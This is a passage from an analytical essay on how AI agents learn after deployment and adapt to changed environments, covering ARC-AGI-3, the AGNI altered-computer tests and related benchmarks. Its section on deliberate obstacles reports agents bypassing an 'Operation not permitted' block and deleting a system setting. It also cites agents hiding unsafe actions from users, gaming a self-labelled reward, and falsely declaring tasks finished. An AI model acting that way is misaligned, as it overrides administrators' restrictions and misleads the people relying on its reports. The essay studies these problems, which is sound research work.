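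|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the conversation | A message, search or system prompt | While the text is in the input | User, harness and model | Mostly the user |
| Written memory | A rule in the harness, or the model | Until something changes the note | Harness or model, from past sessions | Often nobody, unless the user reads the notes |
| Test-time training | Usually each new task | Usually until the task ends | A procedure that designers wrote | An automatic score, if there is one |
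| Retraining | The developers | Until the next version | The developers | The developers, before release |

None of the models in the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here changed its own weights while answering. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues still described the knowledge in a model's weights as a snapshot of an earlier time, and the agents that *PACMI* discusses carry information between sessions in stored memories. Language models available in late 2026 therefore seem to learn after deployment mainly through text. This conclusion is tentative because these papers would not show whether a company was quietly updating its product's weights from users' conversations. Companies may also use conversations to train a later version, but developers still start that training and choose the data.

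### The case for learning that the system starts itself

Bing Liu and his colleagues think an agent should learn on the job, as people do, without waiting for engineers. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguish this from "open world learning", in which a system can detect something new but people label it and engineers start the retraining. In self-initiated learning, the system does the following:

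1. It detects items that don't fit any category it knows.
2. It obtains labels for them, collects more examples if necessary, and sets itself a new learning task.
3. It learns the new category without retraining on all the old ones.

Anyone nearby can supply the labels. A hotel guest can tell the greeting robot their name, and a passenger can tell a self-driving car that the black patch on the road is tar. This information is free and arrives when the system needs it. Liu and colleagues also cite a proof that a system needs good novelty detection to learn new categories well one after another, so in their account noticing is part of learning as well as its trigger.

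A language model that retained what it learned between conversations would not have to work out the date again in each one. It could notice an unfamiliar office-holder, check a reliable source and have the right name from the start of the next conversation.

The argument is less convincing for facts that change than for things that are new. Liu and colleagues focus on new categories and say that a system that can handle those should find other kinds of shift relatively easy. But a question about who coaches a football team looks the same before and after the coach leaves, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag it, even though the right answer has changed. The results on outdated posts and broken legs suggest that such changes are hard to notice because nothing looks new.

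Self-initiated learning still depends on people. The car decides to ask about the black patch, but it relies on the passenger to identify it. Removing engineers from the process makes the system more autonomous, but the people who supply the data may not know they are training it.

### Forgetting, bad data and untested changes

The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what a network already knew. It happens because many facts share the same weights. For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, both equal to 1, and answer one question with a + b and another with a. The correct answers are 2 and 3, so only the first answer is right. Training on the second question alone raises a to 3, which corrects the second answer but changes the first to 4.

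With weights of 3 and −1, the model would answer both questions correctly, and training on both together would produce those weights. The model could store both facts and lost one only because the new training left it out. Mixing old examples into new training can therefore reduce forgetting, but a large model has far too many old abilities to include or test them all. Pęzik and colleagues give the risk of forgetting as one reason developers rarely make major updates to released models.

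False data is a greater danger when a system keeps what it learns. A lie told to a frozen model with no memory affects only that conversation, but a model that trains on the lie may repeat it to everyone. Checking with several people helps when their errors are independent. If 2% of people answer a yes-or-no question falsely, a system that uses the majority of three answers will be wrong only about 0.12% of the time. This doesn't help if the same group of pranksters supplies all three answers. Making a system more skeptical of reports can protect it from lies, but also makes it more likely to reject true ones, as Gemini 3 did with the date.

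The remaining difficulty is checking how an update has changed the model. Developers test a particular set of weights before release, but a model that learns from every conversation soon has different ones. Someone would have to repeat the tests, or the system would have to run them itself and restore the old weights if it failed. The tests would also have to cover more than the new fact. When van Adrichem and colleagues trained a model on text in which they had moved every year forward by 200, it gave the current year as 2223, as they intended, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

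## ARC-AGI-3: games with no instructions

A frozen model can still learn from the text it receives during a session. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well models do this, using games without stated rules or aims. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 as a successor to his grid puzzles. Unlike those puzzles, which present all their evidence at once, the games require players to gather evidence by acting.

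### How the games work

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing happens between turns, so speed doesn't matter. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the prompt explains only that the model is playing a game, that it should win, and how to submit an action. The model has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning.

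Like the earlier puzzles, the games assume only basic knowledge of objects, space and movement. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers wanted each game to be unlike the others and unlike existing video games. To check for similarity, they asked whether one program could solve two games while being no more than half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

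The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly use mechanics that the public ones don't. ARC Prize reports that one competitor found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict the private ranking.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from records of play that the average tester scored 48%.

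### One game, level by level

The public game ls20 has four movement buttons. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes its levels from a preview version. In the first level, an agent sees coloured shapes and a bar. It can find out which shape it controls by pressing the buttons. The bar gets shorter as the agent plays, and the level restarts when the bar runs out. The agent also has to discover that a certain object changes the shape of a key, and that the exit opens only when the key has the right shape.

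Level 2 adds objects that refill the bar, and level 3 gives the key a colour as well as a shape. The agent isn't told about either addition. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two mistakes that agents made at these levels in the released version. One agent assumed that it could use a refill more than once, went back to an empty one and ran out of moves. Another expected the key to stay orange, but it turned blue. By level 5, an object that rotates the key also moves, so the agent has to time its approach.

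These surprises require some noticing, because an expectation that held in earlier levels fails in a later one. The agent then has to decide whether it misunderstood an old rule or has met a new one. In the case of the refill, nothing had changed, and the agent had misunderstood an old rule by assuming too much.

### Counting actions

The score compares the number of actions that an agent takes with the number that people took. Thinking doesn't count as an action. For each level, the human baseline, h, is the median count among the testers who completed it. If the agent completes the level in a actions, then

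level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

game score = sum of (level number × level score) / sum of all level numbers

A game's score also cannot exceed the share of the level numbers that the agent completed. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

Suppose a game has three levels. The agent clears level 1 with the same number of actions as the human baseline and level 2 with twice as many, then gets stuck. It scores

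(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 6 = 25%

If the agent then cleared level 3 in as many actions as the human took, its score would rise to 75%. Real games have at least six levels, so an agent that clears only the first scores very low.

The penalty for extra actions is severe because an agent can win some levels without understanding them. Rudakov and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that maps each level, with each distinct screen as a point and each action as a link from one screen to another. The program tries actions it has not yet tried on the current screen, starting with clicks on whatever looks most like a button. When none are left, it takes the shortest known route to a screen with untried actions.

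This program learns nothing about keys or doors, yet it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the preview. The best entry that used a language model solved five levels of the private games, one fewer than an agent that acted at random with the same limit of 4,000 actions per game. But the map-drawing program could take up to 96,000 actions in a game. If people clear a level in 20 actions and a search takes 2,000, the search would earn 0.01% under the current formula. In official tests it would earn nothing, because the foundation stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions as people take. The program also got stuck in ls20 from level 3 onwards, where there were too many possible screens to search.

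### From 0.50% to 99.9%

The best scores on the private games rose from almost nothing to almost the maximum in under six months:

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

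The March score comes from the foundation's April revision. Particle News had reported the original figures, which put Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37%. If all 55 games have six levels, clearing level 1 at the human action count earns 1/21 of a game's score, or 4.8%. An agent that did this in about six games and cleared nothing else would score 0.50% overall.

Scores were still below 1% in May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, though ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that testers had time to try only one of the model's reasoning settings. No model had overtaken Astra in the results Zeng and colleagues collected in late September.

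ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one run with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out how a game works. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

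This measure doesn't include cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Whether the harness is help

Astra's two scores differ because the harnesses retain different information. The Standard harness discards the private reasoning Astra produces before each reply, so after every action the model keeps only what it wrote in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter preserves the private reasoning and, when a session grows too long, replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

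OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to make sense of the game again at every move, and that the harness dropped the oldest moves when the record got too long. When they kept Sol's reasoning between moves and turned on compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Astra's results fit this explanation. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even when testers set its reasoning effort to "none". As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, that is 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra did better at "none" (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%), possibly because a model that doesn't reason in private puts more of its thinking into the notes that the harness keeps.

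According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts outside support from general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. He rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. A harness from Duke University shows why. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as evidence that strategies people design around particular games don't carry over to others.

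Neither the Standard harness nor the adapter gives the model any information about the games. The adapter preserves the model's conclusions but doesn't notice or diagnose anything for it. People did design this memory, but they designed it for every task, and the human testers also remembered their thinking from one move to the next. The 99.9% therefore seems a fair measure of Astra as people use it. The 62.7% measures how well Astra learns when it has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too.

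Outsiders cannot read the reasoning the adapter preserves, so they can't check exactly how the model reached its answers. Many reports also compare Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% without it, which mixes the effect of a better model with the effect of better memory. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

### Schema: writing the rules as a program

Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which the model records what it learns about a game as a program. Given the current screen and an action, the program predicts the next screen. The model can then do four things, in whatever order it chooses:

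1. It writes the program or revises it.
2. It has the harness replay every recorded action through the program and list the wrong predictions.
3. It searches inside the program for a series of actions that reaches some goal. This uses up no actions in the real game.
4. It submits a plan, which the harness carries out one action at a time. If the real screen differs from the predicted one, the harness cancels the rest of the plan and reports the difference.

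In level 3 of ls20, for example, the model's program correctly predicted 138 of 139 recorded actions, missing only the one that turned the key from orange to blue. The revised program accounted for all 139, and a search then found a way to finish the level in 15 actions.

HYDRA, one of the agents from DARPA's programme, could only repair a planning model that people had written. A model using Schema writes the whole program, so it can add a rule about colour where there was none. It also selects which objects on the screen to represent, so the people who built the harness don't have to decide in advance what is relevant.

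Schema does share the noticing with the model. The model supplies the expectation, in the form of a program, and the harness compares it with what happens. To see how much each part contributed, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and had Claude Opus 4.8 play the ten public games with the highest human action counts:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without replaying past actions | 62.3% |
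| Without searching for plans | 59.2% |
| With written notes instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without checking each prediction during a plan | 52.4% |

The last version did worst. Without the check, 58% of the agent's actions came after a prediction in the same plan had failed. In level 2 of ls20, the agent took 42 such actions, including its return to the empty refill. The model had submitted whole plans in advance, and without the check nothing interrupted them, so these results don't necessarily show that it would have missed the evidence if it had been looking.

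A model that can run code may be able to build such a check for itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, fight and predict where patrols would go, and another to compare its predictions with what it observed. In that game, Astra built for itself the kind of check that Schema's designers had built into their harness, although people still had to give it somewhere to run the code.

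With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% across the 25 public games, compared with 58.7% for the same model with ordinary coding tools. Schema's score isn't comparable with Astra's 99.9%, because the public games are easier than the private ones and anyone can study them while designing a harness. For these reasons, the foundation leaves public scores off its official leaderboard. But results on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, provide some evidence that Schema is not tailored to ARC-AGI-3. When Zeng and colleagues tested Astra on it at the highest reasoning setting, Astra won all 21 public games with Schema and 19 without it.

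### New games of a familiar type

ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization, but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It notes that the games are small and predictable and have definite goals, so they lack much of the real world's complexity. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization, and that its top score required a harness rivals can't use. But Astra also scored highest with the Standard harness, which uses the same prompt for every model, and that is hard to reconcile with the first warning.

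A more serious doubt is whether developers prepared their models for this type of game. The developers had not seen the private games, so success on them meets Chollet's requirement that a task be new to the developers. But they could study the format from the preview in July 2025 onwards, and could have generated many similar games for practice. The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 on those puzzles, the model's reasoning used their number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt did not explain the code.

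The Decoder raises the same possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. The timing is consistent with this: in the results Zeng and colleagues collected, every model whose training data ended before the March release scored below 8% on the private games. The two whose data ended later, Opus 5 and Astra, scored 30.2% and 62.7%. However, the later models are also more capable in general, so the dates alone don't show that special practice caused the higher scores.

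If Opus 5 had only practised the ARC-AGI-3 format, it should do no better than its rivals on other games with hidden rules. Its results on two sets of such games were mixed. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, it scored 43.4, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. On DiG-bench, it won 71.4% of the games, compared with 22.9% for Kimi K3 and 25.7% for GPT-5.5. DiG-bench appeared in August, after Opus 5 was released, and uses strings of text instead of coloured grids. At least part of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar games, though general practice at working out hidden rules could have helped on both ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench.

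Even without special practice, an agent in ARC-AGI-3 knows from the first turn that it doesn't know the rules, so it has good reason to explore and to distrust its first guesses. The paper describes the games as full of "unknown unknowns", which is true of the individual mechanics. DARPA's agents, by contrast, had to notice changes in a task they already knew. ARC-AGI-3's later levels come closest to testing this, since they add mechanics without warning. But after two or three levels an agent can expect the next to contain something new, and the rules it has already learned are meant to keep working. A high score is therefore better evidence that an agent can learn unfamiliar rules than that it would notice a change in a familiar task.

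In one respect, the games are more demanding than DARPA's trials, where people gave agents a goal they could use to judge what was relevant. A player of ls20 starts without knowing that the exit matters, and has to work out the goal while also working out how to reach it.

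## Terminal agents whose computer has been changed

An agent that can learn unfamiliar rules may still struggle when those rules change. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests both abilities by giving agents software tools whose behaviour they have to discover, and then changing that behaviour. Leading models were good at discovering how the tools worked but had trouble adapting when the tools changed.

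A more detailed experiment uses ordinary computer work, which agents do by typing commands into a terminal. Singh and colleagues built AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a system that takes a task an agent can already do and secretly changes the computer so that the usual method fails. They then compare three versions of the task: on the usual computer, on the changed computer, and on the changed computer with a note describing the change.

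### Breaking one assumption

Each task consists of an instruction, a computer and a set of automatic tests that decide whether the agent succeeded. AGNI changes only the computer. Most changes would make poor tests. Deleting a program that nobody was going to use has no effect, and deleting the input files makes the task impossible. AGNI therefore looks for something that successful runs relied on but the instruction never promised. The language model GPT-5.5 plays every role in the process:

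1. It attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. It reads these attempts and lists what they assumed, for example that a certain folder was writable.
3. It proposes changes that would make one of the assumptions false. A change can affect what the agent sees, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do or how programs behave.
4. It makes the change and writes a new solution. AGNI keeps the change only if the new solution passes the tests and the original solution fails them.
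5. It attempts the changed task eight times, with no notice of the change. At least one attempt has to succeed.
6. It reads the new attempts to check that the successful ones dealt with the change and that none of them cheated.

Singh and colleagues selected 345 pairs of original and changed tasks for testing. Of these, 140 come from the Endless Terminals collection, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2.

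### Log files that seem to contain nothing

In one task, an agent has to count the lines containing ERROR, WARNING and INFO in a folder of log files. On the usual computer, it can search for those words because the files store text in the common format UTF-8, which uses one byte for each of these letters. AGNI saved the same logs in UTF-16, which adds a zero byte to each letter, so a search for the five bytes of "ERROR" in a row finds nothing.

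GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 both got counts of zero, and both treated this as suspicious. GPT-5.4-mini looked at the raw bytes, identified the format, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. GPT-5.5 didn't diagnose the problem. It repeated its searches and concluded that the words were absent. Repeating the searches could not help, because they would return zero whether the words were absent or the search couldn't read them. The alarm agent had the same problem when it counted more alarms.

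AGNI's other changes include a hidden setting that adds a folder name to every file in an archive, a table whose header row is repeated halfway down, and an invisible character that stops a script from starting. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, rated 72% of the changes at least 4 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice.

Realistic changes make the results more useful, but they are less likely to be unforeseen in the strict sense. People have probably written about any common fault, so a model's training may well have covered it. The agent has no reason to expect UTF-16 in this folder, but its training data almost certainly included material about UTF-16. AGNI therefore mainly tests whether an agent can recognise a known kind of fault in an unexpected place.

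### Three scores and what they measure

Singh and colleagues define three quantities from the success rates on the three versions:

adaptation gap = usual computer − changed computer

disclosure gain = changed computer with a note − changed computer

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts on the usual computer, 60% on the changed one, and 80% on the changed one when a note describes the change. The adaptation gap is 30 points and the disclosure gain is 20 points. The recovery fraction is 20/30, or 0.67, which means the note reverses two-thirds of the drop in success rate.

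The gap can make a weak agent look adaptable, because an agent that rarely succeeds has few successes to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3's gap was 14.3 points and GPT-5.4-mini's was 29.3. But Mistral-Large-3 lost about two-thirds of its successes, falling from 21.1% to 6.9%, while GPT-5.4-mini lost about two-fifths, falling from 75.9% to 46.6%. The proportion of successes each agent kept is therefore useful to consider alongside the gap.

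### How much the changes hurt

Each model attempted each task five times, using the same harness and a limit of 32 turns. These are the results on the largest set:

| Model | Usual computer | Changed computer | Gap (points) | Changed score as a share of usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 66% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 81% |
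| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 37% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 49% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 37% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | 63% |

The average on TB-Lite was 63.6% on the usual computers and 37.6% on the changed ones. On Terminal-Bench 2, it was 56.2% and 39.8%.

A model's score on the usual computer did not reliably predict its score on the changed one. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the usual computer but about 12 points worse than both on the changed one. An ordinary benchmark would have ranked these models in the wrong order for anyone whose software changes often.

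More reasoning usually helped. When GPT-5.4-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its success rate on changed computers rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, and the gap between its results on usual and changed computers shrank from 44.0 to 32.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 13 points on changed computers, but its gap shrank by only about four because it also improved on the usual ones. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7%, and dropped to 70.8% at high effort.

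GPT-5.5's part in building the tasks affects the results in two ways. First, the changes target assumptions that GPT-5.5 made, which could put it at a disadvantage. The other models seem to have similar habits, though, since on each set every model used the affected part of the computer in at least 90% of its runs. Second, AGNI dropped any change that GPT-5.5 failed to handle in all eight attempts, so the tests leave out many of the changes it finds hardest. A change that GPT-5.5 could handle 30% of the time would have a 94% chance of passing this check, compared with 34% for a change it could handle 5% of the time.

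The average gap also depends on the mix of tasks. Singh and colleagues chose changes that ranged from mild to severe, so we can't infer from the 30.7 points how often a real software update would make an agent fail. The results also don't cover the strongest recent models. They tested no model from Anthropic or Google, and they did not test GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest official score on ARC-AGI-3.

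### Between noticing and a new plan

Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the runs on changed computers and mark how far each agent got:

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised something unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models recognised that something was wrong equally often. Grok-4.20's success rate then fell by about 25 points between recognition and diagnosis, and by another eight between diagnosis and revision. On these tasks, its main difficulty was working out what had changed.

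Two details of the method make the comparison less clear. The judge counted a revision only if it got the agent past the obstacle, so an agent that diagnosed the problem correctly but tried a sensible fix that failed would not count as having revised its strategy. The reasoning settings also differed, with GPT-5.5 at high effort and Grok-4.20 with reasoning off. This may explain some of the difference, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning and did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the changed computers.

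Weaker agents often repeated a method that had already failed. Grok-4.20 did this at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. One repeat can be sensible because some failures are accidental, but Grok-4.20 followed one repeat immediately with another 45% of the time. Weaker agents also stopped sooner. The three models that scored highest on changed computers took an average of 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on them than on unchanged ones, while the three that scored lowest took less than one extra turn. In 31% of its runs, Mistral-Large-3 declared the task finished immediately after a step that had failed or only partly worked.

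When agents revised their strategy, they usually did better if they had made a diagnosis first. In these cases, GPT-5.5 completed 96% of tasks with a diagnosis and 68% without one, while Grok-4.20 completed 64% and 20%. In DARPA's programme, by contrast, being able to describe a change did not significantly improve adaptation.

The two findings may be compatible. A simple change is easier both to diagnose and to fix, so the higher success rates don't prove that the diagnosis caused the success. How much diagnosis matters also depends on the change. An agent probably couldn't count the words in the UTF-16 logs without realising that the format was different. But when an invisible character stopped a script from starting, GPT-5.4-mini only vaguely suspected a problem with the script's first line. It got the script running by skipping that line and never found the character.

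### What the note tells the agent

In the disclosed version, a note of two to six sentences describes what is unusual about the computer. GPT-5.5 wrote the notes and was instructed not to suggest a fix. The notes improved every model's results on the largest set. On average, they recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap (range 59.2% to 82.1%).

Failing to notice the change may not explain most of the gap, since Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong in 80.0% of runs without a note. In theoretical terms, the note turns an unknown shift into a known one. It describes the change, so the agent doesn't have to diagnose it. The agent can also infer that the change matters, since there would be little reason to mention an irrelevant one. And because the agent reads the note before it starts, it can plan around the change instead of using turns on a method that won't work.

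More versions of the task could separate these effects. If researchers told the agent only that something on the computer had changed, any improvement would suggest that the agent had trouble noticing the change. If a full description improved results further, that would suggest the agent had trouble diagnosing it. Researchers could also withhold the full description until the agent's first method had failed, to measure the value of knowing in advance.

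Poor updating doesn't explain all of the 28% of the gap that remained after disclosure either. Some changed tasks take more steps, but the limit was still 32 turns. A perfect agent might therefore do slightly worse on some of the changed computers, just as even the best policy in the mouse example found the cheese less often when the ice got more slippery. Nobody knows the best possible score on the changed computers.

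### Solutions that agents see and ignore

All of AGNI's changes hinder the agent. Engländer and colleagues instead made helpful changes by planting solutions for agents to find, but on Terminal-Bench agents used the solutions in at most about half of runs.

They used the solutions even less on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as sending messages through simulated apps. The help text there listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". This text appeared in 97.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, but the model used the command in 0.5%.

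Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents were avoiding the solutions on purpose by having another model read what agents wrote in the three turns after they saw a solution they didn't use. It found no case where an agent suspected a trap. Agents wrote that they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix faults in real software, over 96% of the agents that ignored the solution never mentioned it.

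An agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what influences it, so this doesn't rule out silent avoidance. But more reasoning made agents more likely to use the solution, which would be unexpected if they were avoiding it on purpose. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used it in 11% of runs at low effort and 37% at high effort. A more obvious file name didn't make the model open the file more often. On SWE-Bench Verified, it opened a file called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST in 7.0% of runs, compared with 8.4% for one called SOLUTION.

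Engländer and colleagues also gave GPT-OSS-120B increasing amounts of help on Terminal-Bench:

| Help | Used the solution | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| No solution file | – | 44.5% |
| Solution file only | 37.1% | 55.9% |
| File, and a prompt to reflect when it first appears | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| File, and an instruction to find and run it | 95.0% | 81.7% |

The model could use the file when told to. The prompt to reflect asked only whether anything the agent had observed might be relevant to the task, but its timing was a hint because it arrived just after the file appeared. The researchers knew what the agent had just seen and why it mattered, so they were doing part of the noticing for it.

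General advice to explore requires no such knowledge. With a basic prompt, the model used the solution in 23.1% of runs. Telling it to explore first and investigate every file raised this to 37.1%, the figure for "solution file only" in the table. The same advice raised its success on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, from 40.0% to 44.5%. Agents given a special tool for editing files completed more tasks but were less likely to use solutions they had seen, perhaps because they went straight to editing.

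Agents seem to be better at recognising obstacles than opportunities, although the two experiments used mostly different models, so their rates aren't directly comparable. We might still expect this difference, because an agent that checks only whether its plan is working will notice an obstacle that makes the plan fail but miss a planted solution that doesn't affect it.

### Training on altered computers

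Engländer and colleagues suspect that ordinary training is partly responsible. Models often learn by imitating an expert's successful runs, in which the computer nearly always responds as the expert expected. The models learn to look for particular information and use it, but get little practice in reacting to anything else. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) similarly suggests that agents rewarded only for completing tasks learn narrow habits and explore less thoroughly.

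Singh and colleagues tested whether altered computers would make better training. They used a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, and trained most versions by a method called GRPO. The model attempts each task 16 times, and the training reinforces attempts that pass the tests over attempts that fail. These are the results on tasks that were not in the training set:

| Training | Usual computer | Changed computer | Gap (points) | Changed score as a share of usual |
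|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half the tasks altered | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
| The same, with labelled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

GRPO training on ordinary tasks widened the gap between the model's success rates on unchanged and changed computers from 29.2 to 45.8 points. The gap grew because the model got better at the tasks. Its ability to adapt did not change, since it succeeded on changed computers about 20% as often as usual both before and after training.

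ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will display. The resulting model kept 38% of its usual success on altered computers, although it never saw one in training. Better predictions may make surprises easier to notice, but ECHO also produced a more capable model overall, so this explanation is only a guess.

Training on changed computers helped more. When half of the training tasks used them, the model's success rate on changed computers rose from 11.1% to 27.6%, and its success rate on usual ones stayed almost the same. Showing the model the same task on both kinds of computer worked slightly better.

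In the last row of the table, the agent has to label each command before running it, stating whether its purpose is to execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Requiring these labels from the finished model, with no further training, raised its success rate on changed computers from 29.5% to 32.6%. A model trained with the labels from the start reached 37.9%.

Singh and colleagues then tried rewarding the behaviour that the labels describe, with little success. One scheme gave credit each time the agent, after a failure, took a step labelled "diagnose" or "revise" and then tried a new fix. Agents then used one of these labels soon after 88.2% of failures, up from 31.5%. But the share of their commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%, and their success rate on changed computers dropped to 25.1%. The reward depended on the agent's own labels for its actions, with no check on whether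 a diagnosis was right.

Engländer and colleagues tried three training approaches of their own, one of which removed files in the middle of a run and later put them back, but none made agents use the planted solutions more often. This doesn't contradict the results from AGNI, because the training methods and the intended behaviour were different, and a model that has learned to get past obstacles may still ignore a useful file.

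It is unclear how far the benefits of AGNI's training extend. The test tasks were new to the model, but the same system generated the changes in both training and testing. On TB-Lite, which comes from a separate source, training on both versions of each task raised success on changed computers only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

The training also teaches a model to expect that something may be wrong with its computer. DARPA's developers could likewise lower their agents' thresholds because they knew a change was coming. A model that is too suspicious could waste time on a computer that works normally, but the scores on usual computers show no sign of this. Once developers have trained a model on thousands of altered computers, its success on one more is weaker evidence that it can cope with changes they did not foresee.

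### Obstacles that someone put there on purpose

AGNI tests agents working alone, so an agent that stopped to ask whether it should get around an obstacle would fail the task, even though some obstacles are prohibitions. In one task, the usual command for starting a server in the background failed with the message "Operation not permitted", and GPT-5.4-mini succeeded by starting the server another way. In another, GPT-OSS-120B had to repair a Python package installer. It found a system-wide setting that stopped the installer from searching for packages, deleted the setting, and passed the tests.

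Both responses were correct because the settings were arbitrary faults that AGNI had introduced. But on a company's computer, an administrator might have chosen the same settings to keep out unapproved software. The instruction to repair the installer arguably gave GPT-OSS-120B permission to delete the setting, but an instruction to start a server does not obviously give permission to get around a block on starting it. To respond well, an agent has to work out why the obstacle is there as well as what it is.

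Agents often act unsafely even when nothing is forbidden at first. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) found unsafe behaviour in 64.9% of runs in which agents met a harmless error. In half of these cases, the agents didn't report their behaviour to the user.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may complete a task by breaking the rules, and they suggest building tests of whether agents respect limits on access. Their training rewards an agent for finishing the task despite the obstacle, so it could make agents more willing to get around real restrictions. Developers might reduce this risk by including tasks where the agent should stop or ask. Those tasks would need some evidence that the restriction is deliberate, such as a written policy or a comment beside the setting, because otherwise the agent could not tell it from a fault.

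## Decision rules that change without notice

On AGNI's altered computers, the usual method stops working, and even then agents that recognise a problem do not always revise their strategy. Changes to the rule that links actions to results are harder to see, because every action still runs but some now earn less.

AdaExploreBench, which Wang and colleagues released in October 2026, tests agents on changes like this. Its 256 episodes are set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In one, the agent plans production. It sees eight measurements for each work order and chooses one of four actions, from weakest to strongest: keeping the current sequence, resequencing the order on its own line, authorising overtime, or rerouting the order elsewhere. Only three of the measurements affect which action is best, and the agent has to find out which three and whether a high value of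 each calls for stronger or weaker action.

An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. After batch 5, 6 or 7, another measurement replaces one of the three relevant ones, and the effect of one of the remaining two reverses. In an example from the instructions for building the benchmark, high machine uptime normally means that a factory needs less help, but during a compulsory maintenance shutdown it means that someone has skipped the maintenance. The agent is never told about any such event.

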